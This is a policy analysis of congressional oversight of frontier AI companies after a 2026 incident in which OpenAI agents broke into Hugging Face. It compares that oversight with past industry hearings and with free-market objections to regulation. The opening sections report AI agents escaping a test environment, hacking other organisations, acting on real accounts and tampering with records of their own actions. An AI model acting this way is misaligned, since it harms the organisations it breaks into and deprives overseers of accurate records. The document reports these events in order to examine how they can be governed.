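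Hawley had more authority because he chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, but he sent a letter rather than a subpoena. His investigation became public on 10 September. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that he asked Altman to answer 16 questions by 1 October and hand over a wide range of documents. He called it "reckless" to continue the tests after researchers knew that agents had misbehaved, and he objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. Kapko (2026) adds in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the request covered internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions.

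OpenAI responded publicly with a short press statement saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. It is not clear whether the company sent Hawley a fuller response by his deadline. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) included the assessment that the inquiry was "only a start".

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's answers were due and a day after company leaders signed the White House accord. The witnesses included Paul Ohm, Daniel Kokotajlo, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. All four could speak more freely than an OpenAI executive, and Painter's organisation had investigated the incident, but none could answer for the company.

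Much of what they contributed was interpretation. Kokotajlo argued that the incident was a small version of what could happen once companies automate their own research, which he gave about a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had already published a warning that models would increasingly seem aligned when they were not. He also suggested that government push the share of computing power OpenAI and Anthropic used for AI research and development down to something like 10 percent, from about half at each company by recent estimates. His statement that several groups of agents had gone rogue was important, but Blumenthal had asked OpenAI about the same pattern three weeks earlier, citing a staff member's remark to *Time* magazine.

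As of early December, no chief executive of a frontier AI company appears to have testified to Congress about the July incidents. The hearing Casar requested in August would have been the most direct test of what an executive reveals under oath.

### Who published the facts first

The sources that members cited in their letters make it possible to trace most of the important facts about the summer's incidents.

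| Fact | Who made it public | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder, probably an AI agent, had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| The agent was OpenAI's | OpenAI | 21 July |
| OpenAI had failed to notice for about a week | Reuters | 24 July |
| Agents had also got into accounts on other services | OpenAI | 28 July |
| Claude models had hacked three organisations | Anthropic | 30 July |
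| An OpenAI model had acted on real accounts during British government tests | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Agents had tampered with records of what they did | METR and Redwood Research | 26 August |
| An OpenAI team had seen a warning sign in late May | OpenAI | 26 August |
| Agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website | Independent researchers | By 9 September |

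Others published each of these before Congress did. The August letter to OpenAI has five footnotes, three to posts by the companies and two to news stories. Blumenthal's letter has six: METR's report, a *New York Times* article, a website set up by the researchers who found the German posts, an online discussion thread and two social-media posts. Hawley relied on OpenAI's report for his central charge.

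Members of Congress used public information well, which is a legitimate part of oversight. They collected scattered findings, noticed what was missing and put pointed questions on the record. But this kind of oversight depends on other people to find the facts, and here the largest source was the company under investigation. If the company had kept quiet, Hawley would have had much less information. OpenAI was unlikely to stay completely silent, since Hugging Face had made its own announcement five days earlier, but nobody outside Anthropic had publicly raised an alarm about its incidents.

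OpenAI explained an event that the public already knew about, but both companies avoided the question of how often similar events had happened. Any such count would exist only in internal records, and a company has little reason to volunteer it. A majority in either chamber could have tried to subpoena it.

### Jensen Huang and the smuggled chips

Nvidia designs chips rather than frontier models, but its case shows what a determined committee can get from a technology executive. Huang had avoided this hearing for some time. He declined to testify at a public session on AI on 11 June 2026 and later attended a private dinner with Republican senators. Elizabeth Warren complained about this in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*. He appeared on 3 December only after he had briefly lost his job in a scandal over his relationship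 with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang denies giving her sensitive information and does not believe she was a spy.

Jensen Huang's private House interview, two days before his Senate hearing, lasted more than 11 hours, according to Mollman and Feldman. Nvidia's general counsel contradicted him the day after the interview, AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported. Investigators can question two people from the same company separately and compare their accounts, which a reader of company blog posts can't do. Nobody has yet done this in public with the engineers and executives of an AI developer.

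Huang answered questions under oath at the Senate Banking Committee for roughly three hours. His admission about smuggling was his first in public, after long denials, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said publicly for the first time that Nvidia had had concerns about Megaspeed, a customer he learned in 2024 was under US government investigation. Megaspeed later seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect all its boxes of equipment, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

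Despite this concession, Huang insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

The smuggling had also been reported before the hearing. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported in March that the Justice Department had charged three men tied to another Nvidia customer, Super Micro Computer, in a smuggling case. Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had then asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's reassurances had misled officials who were deciding on export licences. Prosecutors had therefore supplied the evidence of smuggling, and the hearing added the chief executive's agreement, some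 dates and a clearer idea of what the company had suspected about one customer.

Those additions matter because the United States already restricts chip exports. If Nvidia knew in 2025 that a customer was hiding equipment, investigators can ask whether its later conduct broke those rules. Warren told Huang that he should be prosecuted if he had committed a crime. An AI executive could admit something equally embarrassing, for instance that a team saw agents escaping in May and testing resumed in July. That would not be an admission of breaking a federal safety standard, because Congress has not set one. The Nvidia hearing is therefore better evidence that hearings help enforce binding rules than that they can replace them.

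According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Two bills to tighten controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. It is too soon to know whether either will become law, or whether the hearing will have much influence on the outcome.

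### Education or delay

Supporters of the slow approach can point to evidence that Congress has learned. In 2023 senators asked Altman in general terms what AI might do to jobs, elections and copyright, while in 2026 members asked OpenAI for capability levels, monitoring arrangements and the dates of internal decisions. Blumenthal and Hawley hosted the first hearing and later wrote a bill for government testing of advanced models. Opinion has moved in both parties, and a Republican chairman who wants to know who is liable "when AI goes rogue" is no longer very unusual.

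Congress has learned unevenly, however. At a House subcommittee roundtable on AI in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornographic images and a third about military systems that might refuse lethal orders on moral grounds, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). These concerns are all reasonable, but they need different laws. Senators apparently still needed an introduction to the technology's risks three years after Schumer's forums. In September, Bernie Sanders arranged for three AI experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, to brief them privately for an hour, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported.

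Critics see the same three years as delay. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI would have resisted a law less than it did two years later. Congress held forums instead, and the companies grew much larger and, for a time, less willing to accept rules. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that by September 2026 executives were again calling for regulation, while neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) found that Congress still had not agreed on what to do, although bipartisan talks were under way in the Senate Commerce Committee.

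Congress has clearly been slow, but it is much less certain that hearings made it slower. The bills of September 2026 failed because single senators objected, leaders did not schedule votes and the president opposed restrictions. Fewer hearings would not have removed those obstacles. The complaint about delay fits Schumer's forums better, since he presented them as the groundwork for legislation and they took up most of an autumn when several companies said they would welcome new laws. Even without the forums, a divided Congress might have passed nothing.

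The events of 2026 don't fit either description well. The members who pressed hardest for public hearings, such as Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley, also wanted binding rules. Johnson, who preferred to let the companies police themselves, did not use his position to bring their chief executives before the public. Congress has therefore barely tested the claim that hearings can keep frontier AI companies in check without new rules.

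## What hearings changed in other industries

Congress has barely tested whether hearings change what AI companies do, so the better evidence comes from industries it questioned earlier. Nobody keeps a list of every hearing and what the companies did next, and any selection depends partly on which cases left good records. Supporters of self-regulation often cite video games, and federal investigators measured the results in that industry for 12 years. Comic-book publishers faced similar questions 40 years before the game makers. The tobacco and Facebook hearings are probably the best known at which chief executives answered for a product's harms. These cases are all famous, and people forget hearings after which nothing happened, so this selection may make hearings look more effective than they are.

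### Video games

In 1993 the video game industry had no common label to warn parents about violent home console games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which a fighter could tear out an opponent's spine. Democratic senators Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut and Herb Kohl of Wisconsin questioned game companies at a hearing on 9 December. Just before it began, Sega, Nintendo and a software trade association announced that they had agreed in principle on a standard rating system. *The Ratings Game, Part 3*, a history of the episode, calls the timing an obvious ploy but adds that parts of the industry had started working on ratings months earlier, before the senators took an interest. The hearing may therefore have sped up a rating system that was already coming.

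In February 1994 the senators introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, which would have created a commission to spend a year helping the industry develop voluntary ratings. After that, the commission could have required companies to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games, but it could not have banned a game or stopped a shop from selling one to a child. The commission would have closed early if it found the industry's own system adequate. The bill would also have exempted the companies' talks about ratings from antitrust law so that competitors could agree on a system.

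This threat was unusually well designed because the senators said what they wanted, offered to withdraw the bill if they got it, and asked for something that would cost the industry little. Twelve large manufacturers formed a new trade association, as Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reported, and it presented its ratings on 29 July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Makers Unveil Consumer Rating System* (1994), a panel of three people would review each game's most extreme content and assign the game to an age group, for a fee of $500. The industry's annual sales were about $5 billion. Toys R Us and Wal-Mart, the two largest game retailers, promised to sell only rated games, though a Wal-Mart official said that asking every buyer for proof of age would probably be "cumbersome".

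The Entertainment Software Rating Board opened on 16 September 1994, nine months after the hearing. In *Part 4* of a history that the board commissioned, Harris (2020) quotes a Nintendo executive who recalled that the threat of government action then "slowly sort of just ebbed away". The ratings survived without that threat. Sony, which was about to enter the console market, required them for every game on its machine, so publishers that wanted to reach Sony's customers had to have their games rated.

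### Who kept the games from children

Parents can check a game's label to see what is in it, but the label does not stop a 14-year-old from buying the game. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to see whether they could buy games rated M (for players aged 17 and over).

| Survey | Underage shoppers who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
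| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Six years after the board opened, most children could still buy whatever they liked. Harris writes that games had the worst record of the entertainment products in the first survey. The senators had asked only for information in the 1994 bill, and they got it.

The later improvement is real but a little smaller than the table suggests. In 2005–06, 35 percent of the FTC's shoppers could buy a game at the 306 national retailers they visited, and 63 percent could at the 100 local and regional ones. The 2008 figure of 20 percent comes from eight large chains, judging by the breakdown that the FTC (2008) published. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the 35 percent for national retailers than with the combined 42 percent.

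Several things changed after 2000. The survey embarrassed the shops, and the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* reports that people in the industry were "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. Large retailers joined a council that sent its own undercover shoppers to check on members twice a year, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). When the 42 percent figure came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* noted that many state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban sales of violent games to minors. One House bill, described in Digital Trends' *Law Would Enforce ESRB Game Ratings*, would have imposed a $5,000 penalty on shops that didn't check identification.

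Sales of other products in the surveys suggest that pressure on games in particular made a difference. In 2012, the FTC found, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs, which had the same age limit, to 51 percent of those who asked. In the FTC's 2010–11 survey, 64 percent of the teenagers could buy a CD with an explicit-lyrics warning, compared with 13 percent for games.

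The bans that lawmakers were threatening turned out to be unconstitutional. A week after the FTC's report of September 2000, the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed how little the First Amendment allowed Congress to do. California nevertheless passed a law in 2005 that set fines of up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent games to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because video games are protected speech. Lower courts had by then rejected similar laws in several states. The Court also thought the industry's ratings left only a "modest gap" for a law to fill. Retailers had improved partly because lawmakers threatened such bans, and the threat presumably worked only because retailers could not be sure how the courts would rule.

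The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites the 13 percent figure as evidence that "industry self-regulation is clearly working". Lieberman came to a similar view, and GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group* quotes him saying self-regulation "can be highly effective". They are right about the result, but it took 16 years after the board opened, and for most of that time a government agency was inspecting the shops and publishing the failures.

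### The comic-book code

In the spring of 1954 a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comic books. As *Brown* recounts, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told the subcommittee that no home was secure while crime comics existed in their present form, and he considered even Superman harmful to children's ethics. Congress passed no law. The governor of New York vetoed a state ban because he thought it unconstitutional.

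That autumn the publishers nevertheless adopted a code stricter than most legislatures would have written. It banned vampires, werewolves and zombies and required good to triumph over evil. Many distributors would not carry a comic without the code's seal, and EC Comics dropped its horror and crime titles. The code's administrator later objected to an EC story about racial prejudice because its hero, an astronaut, was black. EC printed the story anyway, in the last comic book it published.

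The comic-book hearings succeeded in the sense that companies changed their behaviour. But many people would consider the result worse than the problem, and a government censor could not lawfully have demanded it. A hearing can lead an industry to do too much as well as too little, with no court to review the outcome.

### Tobacco and Facebook

On 14 April 1994, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, *The New York Times* published internal papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had called nicotine addictive and said the company was in the business of selling it.

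Prosecutors never charged any of the seven with perjury. The executives had testified to their beliefs, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what each man actually thought. Republicans won the House that November, and the subcommittee's investigation ended. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes under existing law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that power. Congress granted that power in June 2009, 15 years after the hearing.

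Lawsuits did lead the companies to change their conduct before then. In 1998 they settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The hearing helped because the public remembered the companies' denial, which their own papers later contradicted. It could not do much more, since the committee had to wait for a leak to learn what the companies knew.

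Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first testified to Congress in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. He apologised and promised to investigate other apps that had collected large amounts of data. The heaviest penalty came from the FTC, which fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order.

In March 2021 a House committee asked Zuckerberg about children's mental health. He said research showed that social apps could have benefits when people used them to connect with others. In August two senators asked Facebook for its research but did not receive it. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. In a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three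 teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Haugen testified to the Senate in October.

Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in late September 2021, three days before one of its executives was due to testify. The pause looks like a response to publicity, including the coming hearing. Congress has been much slower to legislate. Bills for a general privacy law failed in 2022 and 2024, and the children's internet safety bill was still stalled in September 2026.

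In both the tobacco and social media industries, the chief executives' answers were less informative than documents the committees did not have. An outside test, such as sending a teenager into a shop to try to buy cigarettes, could not have revealed what tobacco executives believed about nicotine or what Facebook's researchers had found.

### Drug prices and toxic chemicals

Case histories cannot show what companies would have done if nobody had threatened them. Two statistical studies come closer to showing this by comparing companies or places under different amounts of pressure, but neither isolates the effect of a hearing.

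Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied drug companies in 1993, when President Clinton's health-care plan seemed likely to limit prices. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to hold its members to price rises no faster than inflation. The department refused on 1 October. Ellison and Wolfram looked at the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs and found that many companies had apparently coordinated anyway. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes in the data were rises of almost exactly 4.2 percent. No other half-year between 1989 and 1996 had as dense a cluster.

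If political pressure was the cause, the companies with the most to fear from price controls should have been the most likely to join in. Ellison and Wolfram used two measures of this exposure. Companies that earned more from drugs for the elderly, which the government could most easily control through Medicare, were more likely to choose a 4.2 percent price rise, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Companies with longer-lasting patents were not clearly more likely to do so. In 1992, before the threat peaked, companies with more drugs for the elderly had been less likely to choose rises of around that size.

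The restraint was also weaker than it looked. Consumer inflation had not been above 4.0 percent since July 1991, so 4.2 percent was more than the companies had pledged. List prices are public, but most buyers negotiate discounts. Ellison and Wolfram found much weaker signs of coordination in the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics. They could not tell whether the companies had tried to hold down those prices and failed or had only wanted to look restrained. An AI company would also be tempted to only look restrained if a committee saw nothing but its public commitments.

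Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found a similar response to the threat of regulation among companies that released toxic chemicals. They tracked 17 chemicals across the American states from 1987 to 1992, when total releases fell by 40 percent although, by their account, no rule required the cuts. They could not observe the threat directly, so as a proxy they used membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a share of each state's population. A state with a larger share of members should have more people ready to campaign for a law.

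States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries, and those releases fell more over the period. People who care about the environment may move to cleaner states, so Maxwell and colleagues predicted membership from other factors, such as education and voting, and used the prediction in place of the actual number. This only partly solves the problem, because well-educated states may differ from others in many ways that affect pollution. Membership may also reflect pressure from customers or neighbours that has little to do with legislation.

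The wider economy matters too. The Society Pages summarises a later study by Paul Stretesky and colleagues that compared criminal prosecution of polluters with companies' self-monitoring. Each was associated with lower toxic releases, but neither had any effect once the researchers accounted for economic output and the number of factories.

Even if Maxwell and colleagues are right about the threat, the companies they studied were subject to binding rules. A 1986 federal law required factories to report how much of each chemical they released, and the government published the figures. Maxwell and colleagues think this made the threat stronger by sparing campaigners the work of finding out who was polluting. They also cite research showing that the companies whose shares fell most when the figures first came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is good evidence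 for a disclosure law, but weak evidence of what would have happened if Congress had merely asked the companies about their chemicals at a hearing.

### What companies do after they testify

More recent research examines hearings themselves, but focuses more on advertising and share prices than on safety. Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2022), in *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication*, collected 450 appearances by 213 corporations at congressional hearings between 2015 and 2019. They selected industries whose companies testified at least three times in a year, reasoning that one appearance might be friendly but repeated ones usually mean trouble. They then compared advertising in areas represented by members of the relevant committees with advertising elsewhere.

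Advertising rose in both areas, but the increase was 132 percent larger where the committee members' voters lived. The difference was greater in election years and when a chief executive had testified. Cuny and colleagues give the example of Facebook's 2018 campaign, in which the company told the public it would do more to keep people safe. In the version published in 2026, they add that companies seem to use this advertising as a substitute for lobbying.

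Companies respond to hearings by spending substantial sums on advertising. Cuny and colleagues did not test whether the companies also fixed the problems they had testified about, or whether the advertising prevented any laws. A company could both advertise and fix its product, but advertising is often quicker and cheaper.

Studies of share prices conflict, so they do not settle how much companies fear a hearing. In *Market reactions to non-market strategy*, Ridge, Ingram and colleagues found that share prices rose around the time a company testified, and rose more for high-status witnesses. They see testimony as a sign of political influence. *A source of new information*, a thesis covering 99 companies and 117 hearings on business regulation from 2000 to 2005, found that share prices fell, and fell most for politically sensitive companies. The results may differ because the studies covered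 different kinds of hearings, since an invitation to advise a committee is better news for a company than a summons to explain a scandal.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Four conditions recur in explanations of the successes: outsiders can see the result, the threat of a law is credible, few companies are involved, and someone can correct the harm later. The table applies these conditions to the cases above, though some entries are matters of judgment.

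| Case | Visible result | Credible threat of a law | Few companies | Correctable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes, labels and sales | Yes | Yes, about a dozen large makers | Mostly |
| Comic books | Yes | In some states | No, but few distributors | Mostly |
| Drug prices | List prices only | Yes, in 1993 | No | Mostly |
| Toxic chemicals | Yes, by law | In some states | No | Partly |
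| Tobacco | Not what the companies knew | Briefly | Yes | No |
| Facebook | Not the internal research | Weak | Yes, one | Partly |

Having few companies seems to matter least. Tobacco had seven large companies and resisted for years, while the drug industry coordinated even though three-quarters of its sales were spread across more than 20 companies. It may help more to have someone who can make the rest comply, as Sony could with game publishers. Frontier AI has few companies, but they compete hard with one another and there is no obvious equivalent of Sony.

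The threat of an AI law is moderate at best. In early 1994, the senators who wanted video game ratings belonged to the party that held both chambers and the White House, but the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could face a veto. AI laws that governed security or testing rather than model output would probably face fewer free-speech problems than the video game laws did.

How much outsiders can see depends on which problem Congress is asking about. The FTC could have teenagers test a chatbot's age checks, much as it had them test shops, and anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. Hearings have a reasonable chance of changing practices like these, and the response to the 2025 hearing on chatbots and minors fits that expectation. But outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the company agrees or a law requires it. For the frontier AI dangers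 that worry people most, committees are closer to where they were with tobacco, when they depended on someone leaking company documents.

The costs also differ. A rating cost a game maker $500, and the drug companies gave up less than they appeared to. A company like OpenAI could similarly afford to hire an auditor, but stopping a training run or delaying a release by months could cost it far more than any of these industries gave up after a hearing alone.

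The public can safely wait longer for an industry to fix a problem when the harm can be corrected. Between 1994 and 2010, the game industry designed ratings, failed to enforce them, learned of the failure from the FTC's surveys and tried again. Because of the delay, many teenagers played games meant for adults. Many AI harms can also be corrected, and a company can withdraw a bad chatbot feature in an afternoon. But it cannot recall a model whose weights have been stolen, or undo a mass-casualty attack that a model helped someone carry out.

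## Free-market objections: knowledge, cost and regulatory capture

Hearings have worked best on harms that an industry could correct later, and some harms that frontier AI might cause would be permanent. Permanent harms are a reason for binding rules only if the rules would help, and free-market writers doubt that they would. They argue that regulators know too little to write good rules, that compliance costs burden small companies most, and that the largest companies end up shaping the rules. Politicians often add that rules would let China take the lead in AI.

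### What a regulator cannot know

The argument from knowledge has four premises.

1. The knowledge needed to guide a new technology is scattered among the people who build and use it, and much of it is local, changing and unwritten.
2. No regulator can gather that knowledge in time to use it.
3. People find out what a technology is good for, and how to live with its faults, mostly by trying it.
4. Courts, customers and competitors can deal with most mistakes after they happen.

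Free-market critics conclude that government should allow new technology by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it in advance should have to prove the danger.

The knowledge objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued against central planning of a whole economy. When tin becomes scarce somewhere, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. He argued that a planning board could not do as well, because officials would lose the details that matter when they turned what people know into statistics. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", such as a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers.

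Adam Thierer, a technology analyst, turned this into a policy for inventions. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) used the title phrase to mean that people may experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. His main example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. A 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending e-mail for profit over the internet's forerunner was illegal. The officials who imposed the ban probably could not imagine online shops or search engines, so nobody counted their absence as a drawback. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) builds on Thierer's argument and proposes that judges, rather than legislators, take the lead, with the law responding after a harm has occurred.

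Some members of Congress reason similarly. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reported that Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress had the expertise to steer an emerging technology. He suggested repealing Section 230, the law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post, which would leave more of the work to the courts. But Patronis also said AI needs oversight and a kill switch.

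The argument is convincing about the uses of AI, because nobody in Washington can know how a hospital or a law firm would best use a model, and a rule that tried to settle this in advance would probably forbid something valuable. It is less convincing about the dangers of the models themselves. Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody still has to choose them and that scientific knowledge is only part of what matters. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and the evidence is concentrated in a handful of companies rather than spread among millions of people. Prices do not help much either. Everyone who uses tin can respond to its price, but no price reflects how much risk an AI company's model puts on strangers.

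In *The Road to Serfdom*, published a year before the essay, Hayek accepted safety rules such as restrictions on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, as long as their benefits exceeded their costs.

### When learning from mistakes comes too late

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. The obvious reply to Thierer is the principle explained in *Big bang, low bar* (2023), that greater potential damage should lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harm spreads as it does in a pandemic, the damage from delay multiplies. An outbreak that doubles every week is about 1,000 times larger after ten weeks. An AI agent that copied itself from one computer to another might spread like that, unlike a bad answer from a chatbot.

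Thierer makes an exception for some of these cases. According to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he would accept precautions if regulators could show that a development might have irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences, such as drones flying just above airport runways. A model that helped a terrorist design a weapon might not meet the "immediate" condition, because it might do no visible harm for a year after its release. By then its developer might have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

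Thierer's views on frontier AI allow government a larger role than his book might suggest. In a statement to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety of frontier models, and said that Congress could give them more authority and money. He was mainly trying to stop the states from regulating those models. He has also asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation.

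Suppose that holding back a model for a year would cost society *b* in lost benefits. Let *p* be the chance that the model would cause a disaster, *D* the damage, and *r* the chance that a year of study would reveal the danger in time. Ignoring everything else, waiting is worthwhile if

*b* < *r* × *p* × *D*.

If *b* is $10 billion, *p* is 1 percent and *D* is $2 trillion (all invented figures), the expected damage *p* × *D* is $20 billion. If *r* is 0.6, waiting saves $12 billion on average and costs $10 billion, so the company should wait. If *r* is 0.3, waiting saves only $6 billion and the company should go ahead. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about delay, because one thinks researchers learn by studying the model and the other thinks they learn by letting people use it.

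*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses this choice with a formal model. In the model, society learns both by doing, which is risky because the technology is irreversible, and by waiting, which has a drawback because people are impatient. The paper favours a speed limit that adapts over time. It also argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper made this argument in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the claim about harm but supports the claim about learning, because running the agents taught people how agents escape.

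### Resilience instead of prevention

In their article *Risk and Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky compare two strategies for dealing with disasters. Anticipation means trying to stop a harm before it occurs, so it requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge and organisation that will help with whatever goes wrong, including things nobody predicted. The Wildavskys think it is often impossible to get the knowledge that anticipation requires.

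Wildavsky and Wildavsky also argue that prevention can cause deaths by making people poorer, because richer people are healthier. They cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. They argue that supporters of a safety rule that makes a country poorer should count the resulting deaths, and that the precautionary principle wrongly assumes there are none.

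That principle has stronger and weaker versions. Thierer describes one that would restrict an invention until its developer proves that it will cause no harm. San Francisco's 2003 version, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote, only prevents the city from citing a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone protective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on something closer to San Francisco's version when it argues that AI's threat to humanity could, in theory, require precautionary regulation even though scientists disagree about the threat. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release, is nearer to the version Thierer attacks, while a duty to publish a safety framework is far from it.

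The break-in at Hugging Face fits Wildavsky's view fairly well. OpenAI tried to anticipate harm by using a closed test environment, which failed. The victims then repaired the damage, and they and OpenAI improved their defences. But the break-in is evidence only about harms from which everyone can recover.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* accepts that resilience is not always enough and that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through the system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So the disagreement is over whether frontier AI has created those conditions, or soon will.

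Resilience also depends on learning about errors, which a duty to report incidents would help with without requiring a regulator to predict anything. Wildavsky's argument is therefore a strong objection to detailed technical standards and licences, but it barely applies to a disclosure law.

### A fixed cost for firms of different sizes

The argument from cost starts with simple arithmetic.

1. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and paperwork whatever its size.
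2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
3. Some small companies will therefore close, sell themselves to a larger one or never start.
4. Buyers then have fewer products to choose from, and the surviving companies have less reason to improve theirs.

Free-market critics conclude that broad rules do more harm to innovation and competition than their safety benefits are worth. Thierer's 2025 statement expresses the second premise with a borrowed phrase, "paperwork favors the powerful."

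In this invented example, a rule costs every company it covers $5 million a year. In the last column of the table, the rule exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, the threshold in California's law.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1.0% | 0% |
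| $500 million | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without the threshold, the cost of compliance as a share of revenue would be 1,000 times higher for the smallest company than for the largest. It would probably ruin a firm that earns $20 million but barely affect one that earns $20 billion. The threshold removes that problem but creates a smaller one, because it gives companies just below it some reason to stop growing. A company with revenue of $499 million and a profit margin of 20 percent would need another $25 million in sales to earn back the $5 million compliance cost. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by phasing the duties in.

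Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model and remain exempt. California's law partly deals with this by covering developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though those below the revenue line have lighter duties. It does not apply to other companies, such as a start-up that builds a legal research tool on somebody else's model.

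If five large companies each paid the $5 million, the total would be $25 million a year. If the rule's only benefit were to make a $1 billion disaster less likely, it would pay for itself by cutting the annual chance of one by 2.5 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.025 percentage points would be enough. The cost of paperwork is therefore a weak objection to a rule that covers only a few very large companies, provided the rule has some real effect on safety.

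Delay is a better objection. If a licensing agency held up a product worth $20 billion a year for one month, it would postpone about $1.7 billion in sales, more than 300 times the annual paperwork bill in the example. Customers would also lose a month's use of the product. Thierer worries most about this kind of delay, which comes from rules that make companies wait for permission.

### The record of Europe's data protection law

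The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the broad technology rule whose effects have been measured best. It governs how organisations handle personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

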